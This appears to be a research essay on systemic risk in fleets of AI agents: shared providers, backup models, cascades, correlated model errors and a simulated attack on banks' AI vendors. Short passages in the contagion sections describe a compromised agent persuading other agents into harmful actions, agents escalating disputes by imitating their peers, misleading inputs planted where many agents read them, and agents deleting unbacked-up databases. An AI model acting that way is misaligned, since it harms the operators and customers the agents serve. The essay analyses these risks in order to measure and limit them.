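Complements also explain how a small stoppage can have very large effects. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) describes how strikes at two General Motors parts plants in 1998 led 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants to shut down. It also cites evidence that when a natural disaster hits one of a firm's suppliers, the firm's other suppliers lose business too. If they had been selling substitutes, they would have gained business.

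In the table for agents, adding up reliance on complements gives an upper bound on the loss, because a case that needs two broken services fails only once but is counted twice. The bound is close to the actual loss when faults are small and rarely coincide. It is useless when rows total far more than 100%, and if the dependencies form loops, the sum may not be finite.

A substitute for a provider reduces the agent's entry for that provider in the table. If an agent sends all its work to P but has a backup provider that takes over in nine outages out of ten, its effective exposure to an outage at P is 10% rather than 100%. If both providers can suffer the same fault, such as a power failure at a data center they share, the exposure to that fault stays at 100%.

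### What happens when a backup model takes over

The nine-out-of-ten figure is invented, and no public study has measured how often customers' backups work during real outages at model providers. Experiments do show what happens when one model has to continue another's work.

A backup model can take over a simple conversation almost seamlessly. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated failures of an OpenAI model in 150 conversations, each repeated five times, with an Anthropic model as the backup. The user mentioned a fact at the start, such as a favorite cuisine, and asked about it just as the first model failed. The backup recalled the fact in 744 of 750 cases when it received the whole conversation, and in none when it received only the last message.

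Pandey and Singh, who work at a company that builds software for such switching, seem too harsh in presenting the 0% result as the industry standard. They report that LiteLLM, a widely used switching program, sends the backup the same request, and in the usual format that request contains the whole conversation.

Switching models is harder on longer tasks, because the new model inherits half-finished work. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested switching models in the middle of software repairs as a way to save money, but the switch from a strong model to a weaker one resembles using a backup in an outage. Claude Opus 4.7 alone solved 76% of the tasks, and the rate was 66% when the cheaper Haiku 4.5 took over partway. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its cheaper sibling Luna, the rate fell from 86% to 81%. Relative to the strong model's rate, the loss was about 13%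 in the first case and 6% in the second, compared with a total loss if there had been no backup.

Both models in each pair come from the same company, so a company-wide outage could take out both. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested takeovers between models from different makers, again to save money. The model taking over was Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a company's own workstation and so is a plausible backup even if every cloud provider is down. GPT-5.6 Sol alone solved 68% of difficult programming tasks. The success rate was 57% when Qwen took over at 30% of the way through, and 67% when it took over at 60%. With Kimi K3 as the first model, the rate fell only from 73% to 70% even with the early switch. An outage may therefore do little harm near the end of a task, but can do more if it comes early.

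Switching models was easier in these experiments than it would be in a real outage. The researchers chose when to switch, and all the files that the first model had edited were still available. They also tested programming, where an agent can run the code to check whether it works. By contrast, a refund agent that loses its model just after sending a payment instruction may be unable to tell whether the payment went through.

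Backups can also spread a failure from one provider to another. Pandey and Singh first tried a free version of Google's Gemini as a backup, which accepted 15 requests a minute. When 100 conversations switched to it at once, it rejected most of them, and all the rejected ones retried every two seconds. These retries kept the limit from resetting, and the switching system crashed. Random and steadily longer waits between attempts stopped the retries from synchronizing, but they don't add capacity to the backup.

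A larger market could have the same difficulty with paid services. Suppose two providers each have capacity for 100 units of work and each handle 70. If one fails and all its customers switch to the other, the second provider receives 140 units and has to turn away 40. That is still less than the 70 units that would be lost without backups. But if the second provider turns away requests at random, its original customers lose about 29% of their work, although none of them relied on the provider that failed. Losses in the cross-holding model travel from a firm to its owners, while here they travel from customers to a supplier and then to that supplier's other customers. Lists of dependencies don't include this link.

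### Why duplicated suppliers can still fail together

Elliott, Golub and Leduc combine complements and substitutes in one model. Each firm needs *m* different inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. Every link to a supplier works with probability *x*, independently of the others. A firm can produce if, for each input, it has at least one working link to a supplier that can itself produce. Suppliers need inputs in the same way, down to a bottom layer of firms that can always produce.

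The chance *r* that a firm can produce follows in three steps. A given supplier comes through with probability *xr*, because both the supplier and the link to it have to work. All *n* suppliers of one input let the firm down with probability (1 − *xr*)ⁿ. The firm needs at least one of them for every one of its *m* inputs, so in a network with very many layers:

*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ

With fewer layers, we start at the bottom with *r* = 1 and apply the right-hand side once per layer. For an agent, *m* = 2 and *n* = 2 could mean that it needs a model and a database and has two suppliers of each. The results for this case are:

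| Links that work | Agents that work, one layer | Five layers | Unlimited layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 96.6% |
| 85% | 95.6% | 89.5% | 86.3% |
| 84% | 94.9% | 87.2% | 0% |
| 80% | 92.2% | 73.5% | 0% |

The last column contains a sudden collapse, which Elliott, Golub and Leduc call a precipice. For *r* > 0, substituting *y* = *xr* into the equation with *m* = *n* = 2 gives *xy*(2 − *y*)² = 1. The largest value *y*(2 − *y*)² can take is 32/27, at *y* = 2/3, so *r* = 0 is the only solution once *x* is below 27/32, or about 84.4%. At that point *r* is 64/81, or about 79%, and a tiny further drop in the quality of all links reduces it to zero.

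The collapse requires complementary inputs and fixed supplier relationships. If firms need only one kind of input and have two suppliers for it, reliability declines smoothly and reaches zero when half the links work. If firms could choose among all working suppliers, as in a spot market, the results would be those in the one-layer column, which has no precipice. A routing service that sends each request to any working model gives an agent something close to a spot market for models, but an agent seldom has such a choice for a retailer's own order database.

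How much of this applies to agents depends on the model's assumptions, several of which fit badly. The precipice appears only in extremely deep networks. With 84% of links working, 79% of agents still work when there are 20 layers, and the figure gets close to zero only after about 50. An airliner may have a very deep supply chain, but the chain from the refund agent to the data center had three links. With five layers, the share of working agents falls steeply as links become less reliable, but there is no precipice. Commercial services also work far more than 84% of the time, and at 99% a network with duplicate suppliers is very safe. If every input had just one supplier, an agent on top of five layers would depend on 62 links and, even with each link working 99% of the time, would work only 54% of the time.

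The independence assumption is a more serious problem. Each firm in the model draws its suppliers at random from infinitely many small ones, so no single firm matters to the whole. Agents' supply chains instead narrow toward a few model providers and cloud hosts. The 62 links might lead to only three companies. Duplicates that depend on the same company further up the chain don't provide independent backup, and the 99.98% would then be much too optimistic. Elliott, Golub and Leduc do relax other assumptions, and argue that the precipice remains when products need different numbers of inputs, when firms rather than links fail, and when a disruption destroys only part of the output.

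Their model also gives a reason to expect too few backups. Firms pay to make their supply links more reliable, but some of the benefit goes to customers further along the chain. For networks in which each firm needs at least three inputs, they prove that firms' own choices can leave the whole network at the precipice over a range of conditions. A planner who cared about total output would never choose that point, since a little more spending there would make the network much safer. A tool service deciding whether to pay for a second model provider faces a similar choice, because the agents that use it would share the benefit.

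### Outages end, but some of the damage stays

Bankrupt firms rarely recover, and the cross-holding model does not include time. An outage at a provider, however, usually ends within hours or days, and its length affects the average loss as much as the exposure does. If P is down for two hours in a 30-day month, the agent with a 62% exposure loses about 0.17% of its month's work, or perhaps nothing if the refunds can wait.

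In 75 of the 156 incidents at Microsoft, engineers only monitored the fault, an approach that Ranganathan and colleagues associate with faults that are brief or correct themselves. But a quarter of the incidents in April 2025 took longer than about 32 hours to bring under control, and a quarter of those in May took longer than 49 hours. Rerouting traffic to healthy equipment was the first effective remedy in only 7 cases. Engineers still had to decide on much of the rerouting by hand and often tried something else, so the low count doesn't show that rerouting works badly.

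Whether a loss crosses a threshold also depends on how long it lasts. A retailer might tolerate an agent at 38% of its function for an hour but not for a day. For a failure to cascade, the loss must be large and each outage must last longer than the next agent's queue can absorb. Two networks with identical tables can behave quite differently if one handles refunds, which can be delayed by a day, and the other screens card payments, which must happen within seconds.

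Some losses may remain after a provider recovers. In the study by Ganz and colleagues, strong models that took over unfinished work from weaker ones did worse than when they did the whole task themselves. Opus 4.7 solved 69% of the tasks it took over, compared with 79% when it started afresh, which was also cheaper. An operator whose main provider comes back may therefore do better to restart the open cases than to have it continue the backup's half-finished work, provided that no payment has gone out yet. Nagaraj and Lee give two examples of permanent harm, leaked data and a payment that nobody can recover, which later good service doesn't offset. The failure cost is often the part of the loss that remains after the outage ends.

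### Faults that leave the service running

A firm's loss of value eventually shows up in its accounts, but a model that returns wrong answers can appear to be working normally. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues five faults in the software that connects applications to several model providers. Two of these faults trigger no alarm. In one, two processes handled the same conversation at once, and the second overwrote what the first had saved. Parts of the conversation disappeared, but every request returned the standard code for success. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they were testing the content of the answers.

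Nobody knows how common such faults are. Invalid output caused only about 5 of the 156 Microsoft incidents, but that count includes only faults that someone detected and rated as serious.

An ordinary backup doesn't respond to such faults, so the alternative is to run several models on every case and compare their answers. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) tested a majority vote among three models that read chemical hazard codes from a page. On the harder pages, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 70. These runs covered only seven substances, too few to compare the vote reliably with the best single model, and the vote could not improve on a model that made no mistakes. Voting also helps less when models tend to make the same mistakes.

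The same agent can therefore have very different exposures to two faults at one provider. If the agent with the 62% exposure to P used three tools on P that all had perfect backups against outages, an outage at P would stop only the 5% of its work that it sends there directly. Wrong answers from P would still put 62% of its work at risk if the tools passed them on, though checks along the way, such as the payment-history rule described earlier, can lower that figure. An estimator needs separate tables for outages and wrong output, and information about backups improves only the outage table.

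## When a shared model makes many agents fail at once

A faulty update to one model could stop 600 of 1,000 refund agents at once. Cutting every link between the agents would not protect any of them from this common shock, though it could stop a cascade.

A common shock can combine with a cascade, as happened in Elliott, Golub and Jackson's simulations when many firms' assets lost value together. Estimating the size of the shock mainly requires knowing how many agents rely on the provider, while estimating the size of the cascade requires knowing how failures pass between agents.

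### How a small correlation changes the risk

Suppose each of *N* agents fails on a given day with probability *p*. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the failures of any two agents, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the share of agents that fail is then:

*p*(1 − *p*)[1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*ρ*]

One agent's failure has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of *N* such variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each equal to *ρp*(1 − *p*). Dividing this sum by *N*² gives the variance of the share of agents that fail. As *N* grows, the contribution of the individual variances shrinks, but that of the covariances does not, because the number of pairs grows roughly in proportion to *N*².

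With *p* = 1%, the standard deviation of the failed share, in percentage points, is:

| Number of agents | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.01 | *ρ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between agents' failures raises the standard deviation of the share that fails from 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points in a group of 10,000 agents. The share would vary as much among 20 independent agents, and adding more agents to the 10,000 would barely reduce the variation.

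The average failure rate *p* and the correlation *ρ* do not determine the chance that a large share of agents fail together, even when both are known exactly. For example, two populations of 10,000 agents can both have an average failure rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.05. In the first, a shared provider fails on about one day in 2,000 and takes every agent down, and on all other days each agent fails independently with a chance of 0.95%. In the second, about one day in six is a bad day on which each agent independently has a 6% chance of failing, and no agent fails on the remaining days. The first population loses all its agents about once every five and a half years, while the second practically never loses even 10% of them on the same day.

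Past records may not show which population an estimator is looking at. The shared provider has about a 60% chance of never failing over 1,000 days. If it doesn't fail, the measured correlation will be close to zero and the population will look very safe.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states that, for three or more language models, individual error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models err together. The proof uses standard probability theory and applies equally to agents.

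### A loss that does not shrink as the fleet grows

In their monograph, Nagaraj and Lee measure the risk of a fleet of agents by its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases.

In the paper's numerical example, each agent has an ordinary loss that averages 0.15 and is independent of the other agents' losses. A common shock occurs 3% of the time and adds 1 to every agent's loss, so the expected loss per agent is 0.18. In a very large fleet the ordinary losses average out, so the loss per agent is 0.15 without the shock and 1.15 with it. The worst 5% of cases include all of the 3% in which the shock occurs, so the expected shortfall, which is the average loss per agent in that worst 5%, is 0.15 + 3/5, or 0.75. Without the common shock, the expected shortfall would fall toward 0.15 as the fleet grew.

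The floor is *μ* + *Mπ*/*t*, where *μ* is the ordinary loss, *M* is the size of a shock that occurs with probability *π*, and *t* is the fraction of cases counted as the worst. This holds when *π* is no greater than *t*. The formula does not include the number of agents. Nagaraj and Lee simulated fleets of up to 2,048 agents and got 0.752, but this only checks the algebra, since the simulation makes the same assumptions as the formula.

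Using several models can lower the floor on the expected shortfall. If we divide the same fleet equally among five models, each of which has its own shock 3% of the time, the expected loss stays at 0.18 but the expected shortfall drops from 0.75 to about 0.38. This requires the five models to fail independently. If the same event hits all five, the expected shortfall returns to 0.75.

A provider can get a similar benefit by releasing an update to a small share of agents first, because a bad update then reaches only those agents. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the only ways to reduce irreversible harm, such as deleting a database that has no backup, are to expose fewer agents or to remove the agents' ability to do the harm. Their argument assumes that reviewers look at an action only after the agent has taken it. They count requiring a person to approve each deletion beforehand as prevention.

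### Small errors near the threshold for spread

For cascades, the corresponding number is the branching ratio, *β*, which is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. If each agent has links to 10 others and a failure crosses each link with 8% probability, the branching ratio is 0.8.

A first failure causes *β* others on average, these cause *β*² more, and so on. As long as *β* is below 1, the average outbreak, including the first failure, is 1 + *β* + *β*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *β*). The limit on hidden exposure in the previous section had the same form, because it also added up ever-longer routes. The formula makes the outbreak extremely sensitive when *β* is close to 1:

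| Branching ratio | Average outbreak | Average outbreak if the ratio is 4% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.80 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 83 |

Suppose an estimator records how many further failures each failure causes, and these counts vary as they would if the failures occurred at random. The estimator would need records of about 2,600 failures, each with its cause correctly identified, to distinguish a ratio of 0.95 from one of 0.988 with reasonable confidence. An error of that size, about 4%, would hardly matter if the ratio were 0.5.

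When the branching ratio *β* is above 1, an outbreak can spread to a fixed share of the fleet, however large the fleet is. In the model that Nagaraj and Lee use, this share *S* solves *S* = 1 − *e*^(−*βS*). It is 31% for a branching ratio of 1.2, 64% for 1.6 and 80% for 2. The chance that a randomly chosen first failure starts such an outbreak is also *S*. So with a ratio of 1.2, about two thirds of first failures die out after reaching a few agents, and the rest spread to nearly a third of the fleet.

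Dividing the fleet into isolated groups limits the damage. At a ratio of 2, eight equal groups cut the largest outbreak from 80% of the fleet to 10%, but an attacker who starts in all eight groups at once still reaches 80%.

Agents that can write to one another give failures a second route to spread, because a compromised agent may persuade another to take a harmful action without exploiting any flaw in its software. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, shared tools and credentials produce a branching ratio of 0.8, and persuasion adds 0.4. Someone who mapped only the technical links would estimate 0.8 and expect small outbreaks, when the true ratio is 1.2. The two ratios can be added only if a persuaded agent can then spread the harm by both routes. If it can only persuade others, large outbreaks don't happen in this example, because each route's ratio is below 1.

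All of this assumes that links are random and that each transmits failure independently. Other networks also have a threshold, but its value can differ. Independent transmission is a poor assumption for agents that fail only after losing several suppliers, as many do in the cross-holding model, because the chance that one more failure spreads to them depends on how much slack earlier failures have left.

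### Agents that follow one another

A fleet can have a common risk even when every agent runs on a different model. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that each agent's harmful activity rises by a fraction *λ* of the average among its peers. An agent might escalate a dispute because other agents are escalating theirs. This feedback multiplies the fleet's average loss by 1/(1 − *λ*). If *λ* is constant, the multiplier makes losses larger but creates no new tail risk in a very large fleet, because the agents' independent losses have already averaged out.

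The result changes if agents follow one another more closely in bad times. In the example, *λ* is normally 0.1 but rises to 0.6 in a crisis, which occurs 3% of the time. With an ordinary loss of 0.15, the average loss per agent is 0.167 in normal times and 0.375 in a crisis. The overall average is 0.173, but the expected shortfall is 0.292. Neither a larger fleet nor a wider choice of models reduces this shortfall. Dividing the agents into groups with independent crises lowers the expected shortfall, but only slowly as the number of groups grows. It is 0.119 above the average loss with one group and still 0.011 above with 64.

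The agents in this example do have the crisis in common. In the model, even a crisis that does no direct damage can cause a common loss by changing how agents respond to one another.

Nagaraj and Lee assume that agents follow one another more in a crisis, but they call this a conjecture, and the question is still open. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models took the place of financial professionals. The models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the humans. However, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which tested 12 models on nine tasks, found that each model tended to conform to a group most on the tasks that were hardest for it. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's uncertainty predicted how much it conformed. Both findings support the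 conjecture if a crisis brings harder tasks and less reliable information, but neither comes from a simulated crisis.

### Testing whether a few observable numbers are enough

An estimator would rather rely on a few observable numbers, such as the share of agents on the same model or the number of steps an agent takes between human checks, than map the network. Nagaraj and Lee propose a way to test whether such numbers are enough. The estimator first calculates the risk in detail from what each agent can do and what controls it has, then tries to predict the result from the observable numbers alone. The numbers are sufficient if the predictions match the detailed calculation; otherwise, the unexplained variation measures how much they miss.

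The test was tried on invented data. Three observable numbers explained 95% of the variation in risk when they were the only important influences on it, but only 53% when a hidden influence unrelated to them also mattered.

The detailed calculation requires much of the information that the estimator was meant to do without. It may be feasible for a sample of fleets, and if its results closely match the estimates from the observable numbers, those numbers could replace the dependency map for other fleets. But a close match is weak evidence if both leave out the same hidden dependency. A poor match doesn't show which influence is missing, because a shared model, contagion and mutual imitation all make agents fail together, and Nagaraj and Lee note that total losses alone aren't enough to tell them apart. Someone would have to change one of these influences deliberately, for instance by restricting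 which agents may contact each other, and observe the effect on failures.

Every number in their examples is illustrative, including the 3% chance of a common shock. They consider the problem of estimating the real values largely unsolved, because a fleet may have had only one fleet-wide failure, or none. Even 1,000 days without such a failure would be compatible with a daily chance of 0.3%, or about one failure a year.

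### A simulated attack on a bank's AI vendor

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulates a common shock and a cascade together. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells software for detecting financial crime. The simulation has 60 AI vendors and 220 banks, with 2,476 links between vendors and banks and 1,400 links among the banks. The largest vendor serves 194 banks, and the median vendor serves 32.

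Each run starts with an attacker compromising one vendor, and then repeats the following steps:

1. Each infected vendor has a 10% chance of infecting any other vendor that serves one of the same banks, and an 18% chance of recovering.
2. Infected vendors impair the banks that use them. The risk is higher for banks that rely more on the vendor and on AI in general.
3. Badly impaired banks pass losses to other banks through the financial links between them.
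4. A bank defaults if the losses it receives exceed a set fraction of its capital.

Leytes sorted vendors into three tiers by a criticality score, which also determines how many banks a vendor tends to attract. These are the average results over 150 runs:

| Tier of the first vendor | Vendors infected at the peak | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks that default | Loss (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
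| Top | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | 1,612 |
| Middle | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | 194 |
| Low | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The average loss was 8.3 times as high for top-tier vendors as for mid-tier ones, but criticality was only about 3.1 times as high. Leytes concludes that supervisors can't rely on a score that treats loss as proportional to criticality.

The table also suggests that losses jump when banks begin to cross their default thresholds. An attack on a top-tier vendor infected about twice as many vendors and impaired 1.8 times as many banks, which is less than the gap in criticality, but it caused almost six times as many defaults. A supervisor with a list of each vendor's customers might therefore predict the number of impaired banks fairly well and still be far off on the losses. Making the links between banks 50% denser raised the loss in the worst 5% of runs by 31%.

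The spread from vendor to vendor is the least convincing part of the simulation. Two software vendors don't normally infect each other just because they share a customer. In the simulation, each vendor shares customers with an average of 41 others, so Leytes calculates that each infected vendor would infect about 22.8 others (41 × 0.10/0.18), far above the threshold of 1. This figure is a poor guide even to the simulation's own results. It suggests that almost any attack would reach most of the vendors, but attacks on low-tier vendors peaked at an average of 6 infected vendors out of 60.

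All the data are synthetic, and Leytes warns against reading any of the numbers as a forecast for a real institution. The 8.3-fold gap illustrates how thresholds can magnify a difference between vendors, but it does not estimate how much they do so in any real banking system.

### How often different models make the same mistake

In the example above, dividing a fleet among five models roughly halved the expected shortfall, assuming the models fail independently. Researchers have tested this assumption for one kind of failure, wrong answers, by giving different models the same questions.

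Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the published answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

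These figures describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, but the variance formula depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* for models picking the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. By the same calculation that made 10,000 agents equivalent to 20, these three judges are equivalent to only 1.41 independent ones.

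If one of these models gets a comparison wrong, another has about a 60% chance of getting it wrong too (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.56). The chance would be 8% if their errors were independent.

Other studies have found similar or higher correlations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models making rough numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. Forecasting probably exaggerates the overlap, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises, and the paper puts the usual correlation among them at 0.1 to 0.3.

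The overlap is not universal. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, although eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another.

The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they fail differently. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were a Gemma and a Qwen, which come from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a much lower error correlation (0.07) between leading models and small open models, but the small models were also wrong much more often. Adding five of them to six leading models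 raised the accuracy of a majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%, while a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% without them.

### When every model fails

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all models fail together, so Chen measured this directly. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), all 67 models from 21 providers gave a wrong answer. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The gap between the measured and predicted rates grew with the number of models, as expected if some problems act as a common shock.

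The count is small, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 may be grading errors, since a wrong answer key or a script that rejects correct answers would also make every model fail. The best model scored 83.6%, which is low for a test on which leading models have exceeded 95% since early 2025. Chen had already corrected one grading fault that mis-scored long-winded models.

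The question format greatly affected how often all the models failed together. Chen found that no question in a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions defeated every model. When the models had to answer 79 of these questions without seeing any options, all of them failed on 10. Multiple choice lets some models guess correctly, and a deployed agent seldom gets a list of options that includes the right action, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often deployed agents fail together.

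A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model, even when at least one model is almost always right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

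Voting has worked better among computer programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write programs from the same specification and ran the 48 that passed an initial test on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Even so, a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three.

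### What a second provider protects against

A correlation of 0.56 does not belong in the variance formula for 10,000 refund agents, because the studies gave several models the same question, whereas agents at different retailers usually handle different customers. A type of refund request that every model gets wrong may cause one error this week and another next month, rather than many at once.

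Shared weaknesses become a common shock when many agents receive the same misleading input at about the same time. The input could be a false entry in a data source they all use, or a message an attacker posted where many agents will read it.

As with a single backup, having several providers helps more against outages than against wrong output. If five providers each serve a fifth of the agents and share no infrastructure, an outage or a bad update at one of them affects 20% of the agents. The studies of shared errors give no reason to expect the other four to fail in these ways at the same time. But all the agents might read a misleading input that causes one provider's model to give wrong output. If the error rates and correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured also held for these agents, the input would on average cause wrong output in 60% of the agents on the other four models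 too, bringing the total to 68% of all agents. With independent errors, the total would be about 26%. Nobody has yet measured the overlap for deployed agents doing work such as refunds, so the 68% only illustrates how wrong an estimate based on the number of providers could be.

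## Which facts about the network each risk estimate needs

The case for a complete map is strongest when someone has to decide which institution to rescue. Jackson and Pernoud (2020), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, give an example with five banks that lend to one another. Bank 1 and Bank 4 have identical balance sheets. Each has lent *D*/2 to each of two other banks, and each owes *D*/2 to one bank and 3*D*/4 to another. Their outside investments are worthless, so each can collect at most *D* to cover debts of 1.25*D*. In the example, a bank that defaults pays its creditors nothing.

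Banks 2 and 3 can absorb the loss if Bank 4 defaults, but not if Bank 1 does, in which case the whole system becomes insolvent. A regulator with enough money to rescue only one bank should therefore choose Bank 1, but could not work this out from the balance sheets of Banks 1 and 4. The regulator could also miss the danger that Bank 1 poses to Bank 3 through Bank 2, because Bank 3's own books look sound, and so do the investments of the banks it deals with.

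The example proves that balance sheets can't always identify the most dangerous bank, but they may still be good enough to estimate the total risk. *Systemic risk in empirical interbank networks* (2021) tests this with loans made from 2005 to 2012 on e-MID, an electronic market where banks lend to one another. It compares the risk in the actual network of loans with the average risk across many imaginary networks that fit the same balance sheets. The total risk was generally similar, but it differed significantly after Lehman Brothers collapsed and again in 2012 when the European Central Bank made very long-term loans to banks. Individual banks were often more or less risky than their balance sheets implied.

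### Same average loss, different number of failures

The gap between total and individual risk also appears in a small population of agents. Suppose each of 100 agents does 10% of its work with its own code, sends 10% directly to provider P, and sends 10% through each of eight tools. Across the whole population, 60% of tool use runs on P. This leaves open which agents use those tools, and the table compares two possibilities during a complete outage at P:

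| | Spread evenly | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that run on P | Five for 80 agents, four for 20 agents | Eight for 60 agents, none for 40 agents |
| Loss per agent | 60% or 50% | 90% or 10% |
| Average loss | 58% | 58% |
| Agents that lose more than 60% | 0 | 60 |
| Agents that lose more than 45% | 100 | 60 |

The average loss depends only on the totals. It is the direct 10% plus 60% of the 80% that goes through tools, or 58%. The number of failures depends on how the reliance is distributed. Clustering raises it from 0 to 60 if agents fail when they lose more than 60% of their function, but lowers it from 100 to 60 if they fail when they lose more than 45%.

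Totals do put limits on the number of failures. To lose more than 60%, an agent needs at least six tools on P. The 100 agents have 800 links to tools, of which 480 lead to tools on P, so at most 80 agents can have six. With the 45% threshold, a similar count shows that at least 36 agents must fail. These limits are wide, but they become useful when the average loss is small. If the average loss in an outage is 2% and an agent fails only when it loses at least half its function, no more than 4% of agents can fail, however the reliance is distributed. (Statisticians call this rule Markov's inequality.)

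Totals are not enough to estimate the average loss once we include the further loss that failure causes. If operators switch off every agent that loses more than 45% of its function, the evenly spread population loses all of its function. The clustered population loses 64%, because 60 agents are off and the other 40 lose 10% each. An estimator who knew only the totals would put the loss at 58% in both cases.

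Total use can also mislead when agents need several things at once. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, show how large the error can be for physical goods, using the market for integrated circuits, worth about $500 billion a year. If making circuits becomes 5% less productive and the economy has time to adjust, the loss is about 5% of what buyers spend on circuits, or $25 billion. In the short run, manufacturers can't find other suppliers, so a 5% shortage stops 5% of the production of everything that contains a circuit. Those products are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion.

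Elliott and Jackson prove that the short-run loss is at most the size of the shortage multiplied by the value of all final products that have the scarce good anywhere in their supply chains. The loss reaches this limit if the shortage hits every maker of the good and all producers of any given product need the same inputs. The loss can be smaller if some producers have other suppliers, although loops in the supply network can cancel that advantage.

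To calculate the limit, an estimator needs to know whether the scarce good goes into each final product and what that product is worth, but not how much of the good it takes. For agents, an outage of a few hours counts as the short run. A refund agent might send P only one request in fifty, but if that request verifies the customer's identity, an outage at P stops every refund. P's share of all requests would then greatly understate the loss.

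For debts between banks, each bank's totals can be enough to put an upper bound on how much the network adds to the expected loss. *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013) calculates such a bound from only each bank's assets, its chance of failing through losses on its own investments, and the fraction of its debts that it owes to other banks. The paper estimates that this fraction is at most 43% among large European banks. When a bank can't pay in full, at most 43% of the shortfall falls on other banks, at most 43% of that passes on again, and so on, so the shortfalls add up to at most 1.75 times the first one.

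If each bank has a 1% chance of failing by itself, the links between banks raise expected losses by at most 1.75%, for any pattern of loans and a wide range of loss distributions. The limit rises to 4.2% if bankruptcy destroys another 50 cents for each dollar of shortfall. But if some bank owed 99% of its debts to other banks, the limit without bankruptcy costs would be 100%, a doubling of expected losses.

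A small increase in the expected loss could still come from a rare and enormous cascade, so we cannot infer from this result how likely many banks are to fail together. The result also relies on creditors dividing a bank's losses among themselves, which the customers of a model provider do not do.

### Tracing a random sample of agents

Counting failures requires the distribution of exposures, but an estimator can learn the distribution from a sample. Whether an agent fails in a given event depends only on its upstream set. Its function depends on its suppliers, theirs depends on their own suppliers, and so on up the chain. The agent's customers don't matter, and neither do agents elsewhere in the system. (An exception is the overloaded backup described earlier, where customers who switch providers crowd out the provider's existing customers.)

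To estimate the share of agents that would fail in an outage at P, the estimator can therefore pick agents at random, trace each one's whole upstream set, and calculate which of the sampled agents would fail. With *n* agents in the sample and a true share *s*, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For a sample of 400 agents, it is at most 2.5 percentage points, whether the population has 10,000 agents or ten million. If the population in the 100-agent example is clustered, tracing five agents would give a 99% chance of finding at least one that loses 90%.

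Correlation between agents' failures doesn't make this estimate less reliable. The estimator assumes that P has failed and works out what would happen to each agent, so the only randomness is in the choice of agents. Correlation does make it hard to learn the risk from a record of past days, since a shared provider may not have failed yet.

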